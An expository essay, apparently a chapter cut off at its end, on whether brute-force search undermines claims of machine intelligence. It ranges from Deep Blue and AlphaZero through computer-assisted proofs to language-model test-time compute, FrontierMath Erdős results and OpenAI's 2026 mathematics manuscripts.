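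Alpha-beta pruning never changes the answer, but a program can save more time by taking risks. In 1950 Claude Shannon distinguished programs that consider every position up to a fixed depth from those that follow only promising moves. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, reports that Shannon thought the first kind slow and impractical. For a long time, results contradicted him. The program Blitz originally discarded some moves in every position, but the time saved often did not justify the risk of discarding a good one. A later version, running on a Cray supercomputer, won the 1983 computer world championship.

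### Intelligence as the avoidance of search

In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, proposed that people and computers solve problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. They called this the heuristic search hypothesis. Since neither people nor computers have unlimited time, they need heuristics, rules that indicate what to try first and what to skip. Newell and Simon thought that a problem solver shows intelligence by choosing well what to try next, which keeps the search tree from growing exponentially.

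The equation 7x + 3 = 2x + 13 can be solved by trying numbers until one fits, or by subtracting 2x and 3 from both sides and dividing by 5, which gives x = 2. The algebraic method also produces a series of expressions, but each is closer to the required form and the search never branches. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search doesn't measure intelligence. A solver needs extensive search only where it doesn't know enough to go straight to the answer.

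They added that if the solutions are scattered at random, no solver can do better than another except by luck, because there is no pattern to exploit. A burglar who tries all 10,000 codes on a combination lock isn't being stupid if nothing distinguishes one code from the next.

The hypothesis gives critics of brute force a principled reason to object, since a program that examines everything isn't making the choices that intelligence is supposed to consist of. But under the same hypothesis, search is a normal part of intelligent problem solving. Critics therefore have to show that a program ignored information that would have reduced its search, not just that it searched.

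Newell and Simon thought brute-force search was an unpromising approach to chess, though they knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work. They observed that the strongest human players rarely explore more than a hundred branches.

### What Deep Blue did

Deep Blue had 480 custom chess chips spread over 30 processors and examined an average of 200 million positions a second, according to Hoekenga. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, compares this with about two a second for Kasparov. In three minutes, a normal time for a tournament move, the machine could examine 36 billion positions. With 35 moves in each position, that is enough to search not quite seven moves deep without pruning and about thirteen with ideal pruning, so even at this speed, up to half of its depth would have come from skipping positions.

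Deep Blue also searched some lines more deeply than others. A program that stops searching just after its queen has taken a pawn will score the position as a pawn won, even if the opponent is about to take the queen. Chess programs therefore follow forcing moves, such as captures and checks, further than quiet ones. Schaeffer lists these extensions among the standard improvements to game search, along with storing the results for positions already searched and reordering the moves. Deep Blue's designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described its extensions in 2002, as well as its evaluation function, which recognised about 8,000 patterns. A grandmaster had helped refine the machine's chess knowledge.

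Deep Blue used far more brute force than Kasparov, but far less than a program that searches the whole tree. Van Gelder goes further and argues that no simple brute-force machine can play good chess because the tree grows exponentially, so Deep Blue had to use its knowledge intelligently. He is right that Deep Blue needed the knowledge, though most of it came from the machine's designers.

Deep Blue's play could also look like strategy. In the second game of the 1997 match, Kasparov offered a pawn, expecting Deep Blue to take it, as computers usually did, but it continued its attack instead. Kasparov was so shaken that he resigned a game he could have drawn, and he later hinted that a person had intervened, though there was no real evidence of this. A sufficiently deep search can show that a free pawn isn't worth taking, and to an opponent the resulting move looks just like long-term planning.

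### The argument over the match

People had already taken most of the positions in this dispute by February 1996, when Kasparov lost the first game to an earlier version of Deep Blue but won the match. *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a New York Times report carried in The Spokesman-Review, collected several of them. Hofstadter, who had once thought chess was creative in the way music is, said, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thought, just as one can fly without flapping wings.

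A year later, the computer scientist Drew McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), he argued that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Both men accept that aeroplanes fly, but Hofstadter compares thinking to flapping, which is one way of getting the result, while McDermott compares it to flying, the result itself. This is the conceptual reading of the brute-force objection, which no game of chess could settle.

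Searle called chess mathematically trivial because both players can see everything and every position has a best move, but the existence of a best move doesn't make it easy to find. By the same standard, every mathematical question with a definite answer would be trivial. He also said that human intelligence requires consciousness, but that requirement would rule out Deep Blue however little it searched.

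Simon called what Deep Blue did thinking, because the machine combined brute force with selectivity, as people do, though in different proportions. He also admitted that when he predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, he had not understood that brute force, more than selectivity, would bring machines up to the human level.

McDermott mainly objected to the claim that Deep Blue showed no intelligence because it searched "blindly". He thought this assumed that intelligent behaviour must come from steps that are themselves intelligent. An explanation of intelligence has to break it down into parts that aren't intelligent, or it explains nothing. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes largely from comparing the position with 10,000 others studied earlier. We call this insight because the right comparison just occurs to the player. If a computer went through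 the same 10,000 positions one at a time, we would see every step and call the search blind.

This answers anyone whose only objection is that the steps are mechanical. It doesn't show that every arrangement of mechanical steps is intelligent, and McDermott didn't claim that it did. Block's lookup machine also consists of such steps. McDermott gave Deep Blue little credit because it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. He called it a "little bit" intelligent, about an extremely narrow subject.

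Narrowness is a better objection because it is testable and later machines can overcome it. Van Gelder asked why Deep Blue couldn't talk about football, and thought computers might need centuries to acquire common sense. Chatbots can now discuss football, though most would lose badly to Deep Blue at chess.

Dennett, in an article for MIT Technology Review (2007), defended Deep Blue by applying the objection to the human brain. He argued that neurons have no knowledge of chess, so whatever they contribute must be brute-force work. In his view, attributing Kasparov's good moves to "insight" or "intuition" means only that Kasparov didn't know how they came to him. Dennett concluded that there was as yet no evidence at all that Kasparov's methods were very unlike Deep Blue's, and described both players as search engines that prune unlikely branches.

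The point about neurons is sound, but the conclusion goes too far. A brain could do an enormous amount of unconscious work without going through millions of possible positions. Recognising a face also takes a lot of computation, and nobody supposes it works by considering replies and counter-replies.

### How far people look ahead

In 1938 the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot studied how players choose their moves by asking them to think aloud about positions from tournament games. Hoekenga reports that the best players considered no more possibilities than those just below them, but went straight to the good ones. The psychologist Neil Charness followed one player for nine years as he rose from weak amateur to one of Canada's leading masters. At the end, the player analysed positions no more extensively than at the start, but he knew much more about them. Newell and Simon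 estimated that a master has to store around 50,000 patterns.

These findings are limited because Charness studied one person, and thinking aloud reveals only what players are aware of. McDermott had made the second objection to everyone who said confidently that grandmasters don't search like Deep Blue. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues avoided that second problem by fitting computer models to the moves people made in a simpler game, a variant of four-in-a-row, and found that stronger players did look further ahead. Perhaps search depth matters more in a game where nobody has 50,000 patterns to draw on.

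People also search, but they do only a tiny fraction of the searching Deep Blue did because they recognise what is worth considering. This suggests a test of the brute-force objection. If a machine's strength comes from search alone, it should play badly without it.

### Chess with less search, and with none

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates how promising each move is (the policy) and who is winning (the value). Before each move, AlphaZero runs a series of simulations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation follows moves that the network rates highly, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried, until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the result to the running average for every move that led there. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, then a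 leading conventional engine, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, compared several chess programs with and without search, including AlphaZero, its open-source successor Leela Chess Zero, and their own network, which uses no search when it plays. Each pair of programs played 400 games in a tournament. The programs also attempted 10,000 puzzles, where every move of the solution had to be right. The tournament ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 75% in a match.

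| Program | Search before each move | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy only | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | None | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | None | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
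| Stockfish 16 | 50 milliseconds for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search helps. AlphaZero with 400 simulations is rated 478 Elo points above its own value network, so it would score about 94% in a match between them. But a better value network can make up for nearly all of that benefit, since Leela's, with no search, comes within 52 points of AlphaZero with search. With search, Leela examines only a few hundred positions before each move, yet it finishes ahead of the faster Stockfish setting and 77 points behind the slower one. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between engines, because they differ in training and in how much of the game's history they receive as input.

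"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" trained a network on estimates from the chess engine Stockfish. For every position in 10 million human games from Lichess, Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each legal move, spending 50 milliseconds per move. This produced about 15 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. The network learned to predict the estimates from the position alone, and it plays the move with the highest prediction. In fast games against humans on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

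Against other programs on the same site, the network was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games when programs don't, that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The "no search" description also has a small exception. In overwhelmingly won positions, the network tended to switch between winning plans and sometimes failed to win. So when it rated each of its top five moves at least 99% certain to win, and Stockfish agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

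A critic could reply that the brute force has only moved from play to training. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) says much the same when it describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. That is a fair account of where the network's skill came from, and AlphaZero also used search in training, when it played against itself. But the network can apply what it learned from those 24 years of search to positions that Stockfish never scored for it. It solved 95.4% of the puzzles, though only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. Human players also benefit from earlier work. Dennett points out that Kasparov inherited hundreds of thousands of person-years of other people's analysis.

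A network can also look ahead without a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the numbers inside Leela's policy network while it chose a move. In positions where Leela finds a single best line, they could predict the best move two turns ahead from these numbers with 92% accuracy. Interfering with the information about future moves affected the network's choice unusually strongly, so the network was using it. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, though this varies greatly between positions.

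This look-ahead is much less reliable than checking every move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which White can give checkmate at once by taking a pawn with the queen. Leela's network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and another move 35.8%. They traced the lower probability to the weight the network gave to defensive considerations around one of White's own pawns. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) likewise argues that learned preferences can override look-ahead in such a network. Even a simple brute-force program finds every mate in one, which is a good reason for engines to keep searching. Stockfish 17 still combines alpha-beta pruning with a neural network for evaluation, according to *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025).

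The tests therefore give the evidential objection some force against Deep Blue and much less against its successors. Deep Blue's success was weak evidence about other games, because its knowledge was specific to chess and its method depended on each position having fairly few moves. In the 1990s the same approach failed badly at Go, where each position has many more. AlphaZero's learning method worked for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although each game needed a separately trained network and AlphaZero, like Deep Blue, could not hold a conversation.

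### Mathematical proof by going through the cases

In mathematics, unlike chess, a search can settle a question for good. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the whole numbers can be split into two groups so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple, three numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 for which a² + b² = c². The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for the solution. More than twenty years later, Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved by computer that no such split exists, in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). The numbers up to 7,824 can be split this way, but the numbers up to 7,825 can't.

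Each number can go into either group, so there are 2^7825 ways to split the first 7,825 numbers, a figure with 2,356 digits. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. If each core had checked a billion splits a second, together they would have checked only about 10^17, a negligible fraction of the total, so the program must have ruled out almost all the splits without checking them individually.

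It could do this because one contradiction rules out a vast number of splits together. A quarter of all splits put 3, 4 and 5 in the same group, and checking those three numbers is enough to rule them all out. Some choices also force others. If 3 and 4 are in the first group, then 5 has to go in the second. If 12 is in the second group as well, then 13 has to go in the first, because 5, 12 and 13 form another triple. The program follows such chains until some number would have to be in both groups. It can then rule out every split that shares the choices that led to the contradiction, wherever the remaining thousands of numbers go.

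Cube-and-conquer, the method in the paper's title, uses two kinds of solver. The first divides the problem into many smaller ones, called cubes, by fixing which group each of a few numbers belongs to. It looks ahead to see which choices will have the most consequences. The second works through the smaller problems. Whenever it meets a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and records that combination so as not to try it again. Newell and Simon had complained in 1976 that search programs used a discovery only at the point in the tree where they made it, and so kept rediscovering the same facts. The search by Heule and colleagues covered every case, but they give much of the credit for its success to heuristics designed for this problem.

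The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes. Someone reading 1,000 characters a minute without a break would need about 380,000 years to finish it. But the proof consists of small steps that another program can check, and Heule and colleagues had them checked. They also published a 68-gigabyte compressed certificate from which anyone can reconstruct the proof and check it again.

The theorem is therefore as secure as the checking, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the solver was intelligent. "It was just brute force" is an objection only to crediting the solver with mathematical ability.

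It is harder to say whether such a proof explains anything. Bill Dubuque argued that it doesn't in a 1996 message to fellow mathematics enthusiasts, *brute-force vs. intuition in math & chess*. He wrote that Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem matters because its methods are useful elsewhere, whereas the computer proof of the four-colour theorem (that four colours are enough for any flat map) added a single bit of information to mathematics. He compared such proofs to chess endgame databases, which list the best move for every position with only a few pieces left. In one of these endings, under perfect play, the white king travels more than once around the board before a pawn can safely promote. Specialists who studied it doubted that anyone would ever understand in detail why this is necessary.

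A puzzle that Newell and Simon discuss shows what Dubuque found missing. If two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62? A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that the missing corners have the same colour, so the board has more squares of one colour than the other, while every domino covers one of each. Both arguments prove that the dominoes can't cover this board, but only the second also shows that they would fail on any chessboard missing two squares of the same colour. By this standard the Pythagorean triples proof explains very little, because it gives no obvious idea of what would happen with three groups.

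Dubuque's correspondents accepted much of this but thought his conclusion was too strong. He had suggested that the database itself might be the shortest possible description of perfect play. Henry Baker pointed out that a program for computing the database would be far shorter, so perfect play does have a compact description, though not one a person could use at the board. Marc Le Brun cautioned that "The presence of complexity is not evidence for the absence of simplicity." An exhaustive search shows that a result is true, but someone may still find a short reason for it later.

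There may be no short reason why a split becomes impossible at 7,825. If there isn't one, a brilliant mathematician would also have to go through the cases, as with the code of the combination lock.

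## Many attempts and long thinking time in language models

A language model can use extra computation on a question by writing many separate answers, or by writing a long chain of thought before it gives one. Both are forms of test-time compute, which is computation used while answering instead of during training. Critics raise the brute-force objection against both because the model may fail many times before it succeeds.

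### Coverage and verifiers

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability that at least one succeeds is:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 250 attempts is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, 250 attempts give only about 2.5%. The average of these chances over a benchmark is the expected share of problems that the model solves at least once, which researchers call coverage or pass@k.

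Random guessing would do far worse than either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^500 = 10^2500 possible strings of 500 tokens. Even if 10^1000 of them were correct answers, random guessing would succeed only about once in 10^1500 attempts. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts must already favor good candidates. Its training has ruled out nearly all the bad ones, much as pruning does for a chess program, and the repeated attempts search only what is left.

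When we measure a model by coverage, we also assume that a person or program, called a verifier, can recognise a correct answer. In the example above, 250 attempts would contain on average 2.5 correct answers and 247.5 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones would accept about 2.5 of each, so an accepted answer would be right only about half the time.

Programmers can run tests on a piece of code, and mathematicians can have a computer check a proof written in a formal language. Where no such check exists, developers often use a second model to rate the answers, or they take the most common answer. A majority vote fails if the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one.

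The choice of verifier also affects how much credit the model deserves. If a mathematician reads 250 attempted proofs and finds the one that works, the result depends on her ability as well as the model's. A proof checker adds no ideas, so the ideas in the proof came from the model or from whoever wrote the prompt.

### What a long chain of thought adds

Within a chain of thought, a model can find out why one approach fails and use that to choose the next, which it can't do across separate attempts. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as roughly this kind of search, in which the solver chooses each step based on the previous ones and stops when it reaches the goal rather than after a fixed number of steps.

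A language model puts each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can't calculate for longer before the next token when a problem is harder. But if it writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result and continue from there. Nwadike and colleagues cite a theoretical proof that an idealised model can carry out any computation of t steps if it can write t tokens before answering. A long chain of thought can therefore let a model use a method that it couldn't use in a short answer, whereas additional short attempts would all have the same limitation.

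Length doesn't prove that the model is using such a method. A chain of 50,000 tokens could contain a careful argument or a hundred poor guesses followed by a lucky one. One way to tell is to run the model again on the same problem, because a lucky guess is unlikely to recur.

### How far repetition goes

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

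If every bug had been equally hard, with a 15.9% chance of being fixed on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. Even if the model had only a 1% chance per attempt on some bugs, it would have fixed 92% of those. Its chance on most of the 44% it never fixed must therefore have been well below 1%.

Brown and colleagues also found that the benefit of extra attempts depends heavily on the verifier, the method used to pick out a correct answer. On two sets of maths problems, Llama 3 models produced at least one correct answer to over 95% of the problems within 10,000 attempts. But when majority voting or a rating model was used to choose the answer, accuracy stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

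Those models are old now, but later ones also ran into limits. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's test set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* concluded from 32 runs of GPT-5 that 100 more attempts would not solve many more problems. Epoch then pooled these runs with those of other models and estimated that the share of problems solved by at least one model would still stay below 70%.

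Newer models exceeded such limits without more attempts. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved six problems each and eight between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. By the time Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, all models together had solved 13 of the 48 problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that a single run of GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, including four that no model had solved before. The model may have tried and dropped many ideas within that run, but the improvement didn't come from repeating the test.

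### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model may only make it more likely to give, on its first attempt, answers it could already have reached within a hundred attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing base models with the same models after reinforcement learning, at increasing numbers of attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then solved more problems when given dozens or hundreds.

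An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any one attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance on 60 of them and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves about 2 and the trained model about 54. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves about 99 and the trained model 60. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing solutions more likely but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve at all.

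Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) replied that coverage gives credit for lucky guesses. Some of the test problems came from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are all whole numbers from 0 to 999. With 1,024 random guesses, the chance of hitting the right answer at least once is 64%. When Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if another model also judged its reasoning correct, the trained models stayed ahead however many attempts were allowed. Guessing probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that, for most of them, the base model had reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once.

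Other studies found that trained models had abilities the base model seemed to lack. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia, in *ProRL* (2025), trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks than usual. It then solved some tasks that the base model had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model then solved problems that combined more than two, which it had not practised. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that, given many attempts, trained models generally lost more correct solutions than they gained.

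These results are compatible if short training on familiar problems mostly makes known solutions more likely, while long training on suitable tasks can also combine old skills into new ones. Most of the experiments used fairly small open models, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributes to the largest models.

The claim that an answer was "already in the base model" is also informative only if it states a number of attempts. A model that samples from its whole vocabulary gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write every possible proof. Newell and Simon's standard for ability is how well a solver chooses what to try next. By that standard, raising the chance of a correct proof from one in a million to one in two is a large gain.

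### A fixed budget for open problems

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of the objection, because nobody can have given the model the answers. In September 2026 Epoch published a benchmark of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all open that August. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 then unsolved. He included only problems whose solution, if a human found it, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

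*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) gives a model one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline library of 476,000 papers. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A separate program then checks that the proof is valid and that the model hasn't altered the statement or assumed what it was supposed to prove.

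Epoch tested five models. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, one for $218 and the other for $247, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also solved a third, but that solution didn't count because it cost $405. Epoch had at first metered it at another model's lower prices.

Epoch then let Astra make further attempts, many with larger budgets. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results, including those from the original run, for the five problems Astra solved at least once.

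| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Astra had already disproved problem 1 in that run, though over budget, so the extra spending added only the solutions to problems 548 and 571. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other problems, two to five each, and solved none.

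Astra solved two problems on every attempt. If it had just been lucky, its successes should have been scattered over many problems and seldom repeated. With a 1% chance per attempt, six successes out of six would have a probability of one in a trillion. The solutions also varied. In what they call a superficial first look, Adamczewski and Bloom counted three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74 and three among the four proofs of problem 126. Problems 548 and 571 fit the objection better, since further attempts clearly made a difference there.

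The extra money achieved little on the other problems, where all 172 attempts failed. If Astra had a 5% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all 172 only about once in 7,000 times. With a 1% chance, it would fail them all 18% of the time, so the results don't rule out that hundreds of attempts per problem would solve many more. A failed attempt in the benchmark run cost about $550 at Astra's actual prices, so 250 attempts at each of the 56 problems would cost about $7.7 million.

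None of this rules out a lot of trial and error within a single attempt, and some attempts lasted more than a day. But the content of the solutions limits what trial and error could have done. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set with n members is at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. A computer could find a set with an unusually small largest member by trying candidates, but that wouldn't refute the conjecture, because the fraction might be smaller than people thought. Astra proved that for any fraction, however small, some set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^n. A proof like this needs a general construction, which Astra built with linear algebra.

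The test may also understate what the models can do, because they had to write their proofs in Lean. When an earlier OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, the argument took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. Even so, the two successes cost about $10,000 each, including the failures, which Adamczewski and Bloom think may be modest for an important open problem.

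### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts generated by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and that most results followed one fixed procedure. Those results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation each.

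If each family corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a result that OpenAI thought worth publishing, though some of these results are only partial progress. The three-hour average also covers only the published results. If the failures took as long, the company used about 32 hours of computation for each family.

OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent (a copy of the model that works through a task by itself), according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. If the company is right, the model didn't get these results by making hundreds of attempts at each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat the claim as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI's most famous result, its September solution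 to the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, did take a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

The success rate also depends on who chose the problems, because a model that picks its own may favour those it can answer. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

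Epoch's list partly avoids this difficulty, because Bloom chose the problems before OpenAI published its results. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's release. That is far more than the two Astra solved in Epoch's benchmark run, although OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether its model tried all 68 or how many attempts it made.

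The proofs may not all be correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean code, while Infobae gives about 42% of the main results. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one undermined two others that relied on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company revised another fourteen. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only errors found on the first day. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

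Lean code is strong evidence only for the statement it proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean proof and found that the two don't correspond. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

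Mathematicians have judged the October results very differently. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers on the work related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers: "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal". Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

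These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because an excellent result can appear in the same collection as hundreds of minor or badly written ones. Poor writing also doesn't show that the model found a proof by brute force. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says that people have found it very difficult to extract any understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. Dubuque had the same complaint about computer proofs that go through cases. A list of cases might contain no further ideas, but mathematicians may still find new ones in the Navier–Stokes proof once someone rewrites its 166 pages.

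### Cleverness and intelligence

In a late 2025 Mastodon post, *I doubt that anything resembling genuine AGI is within reach*, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician and early user of AI in research, suggested that current tools were achieving "artificial general cleverness" instead of artificial general intelligence. By general cleverness he means skill at solving many kinds of hard problem "via somewhat ad hoc means". These means may be random, fallible or reliant on brute-force computation, and they may come from similar tricks in the training data. He thinks cleverness and intelligence tend to go together in humans but are much less closely connected in AI tools. He compares their results to a magic trick, which loses much of its wonder once the audience learns how it was done.

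Tao regards cleverness as valuable, so he isn't dismissing the tools. His distinction also explains why a system can solve a hard problem and then fail at an easy one. It is most useful as a warning against inferring from a machine's success everything we would infer from a person's.

The best answer to Tao is that general intelligence may just be cleverness that is general enough. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* defends a similar view, though it wasn't written as a reply to him. It treats general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that this ability has to come from a single unified capacity. On this view, a large collection of ad hoc methods could qualify, and odd mistakes wouldn't by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence. Human mathematicians also reuse tricks. Adamczewski and Bloom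 note that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed.

This answer is strong against the conceptual part of Tao's distinction but weaker against the evidential part, because it still needs evidence that "broad" is accurate. Mathematics suits ad hoc methods unusually well, since a checker can reject the failures. If Tao is right, the same systems should do much worse where no reliable checker exists.

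Choosing research questions is one such task. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests whether a model can solve problems, not whether it can find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key intermediate results should say than to prove them. If OpenAI's model did pose some of its own problems, those problems would be useful evidence. Mathematicians could judge whether they were worth posing, provided they could also see the ones that led nowhere.

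### What a developer has to disclose

Outsiders can check the brute-force objection only if they know what happened before the success. In a lecture in 2026 that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained about AI mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." When OpenAI published ten results in August, the programmer Simon Willison, in his blog (Willison (2026)), noticed that it hadn't given the number of problems on which it had spent money without finding a solution. In October it did give the total of 4,000, which was an improvement. A developer should report five things:

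- The number of attempts at each problem, including those with reworded prompts. A proof that turned up once in 250 attempts is as true as one that turned up four times out of four, but it is much weaker evidence that the model could solve a similar problem tomorrow.
- The selection method. Readers need to know whether a proof checker, another model or a mathematician picked the published answer, and who picked the problems.
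- The cost, with the failures included. On Epoch's benchmark, one of Astra's solutions cost $218, but the whole run cost about $10,000 per solution.
- The failures themselves. A list of the unsolved problems could show that a model fails at a certain kind of argument, which a total can't show. OpenAI hasn't published one.
- Human help, such as hints in the prompt, corrections along the way and later editing. People edited OpenAI's paper on the Riemann zeta function for readability, which is harmless, but a prompt that suggests the right method could supply the main idea.

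Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the independent group of mathematicians advising OpenAI had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computation used. OpenAI published an average computation figure and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families, but withheld the prompts and the computation figures for individual problems. Epoch published the problems, software and budget for its benchmark, so anyone with about $20,000 can repeat the run on a publicly available model.

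## ARC, a test series built to penalise brute force

Outsiders can use figures on attempts and costs to judge how much trial and error went into a success. François Chollet wanted a test on which neither trial and error nor an enormous amount of practice would help much.

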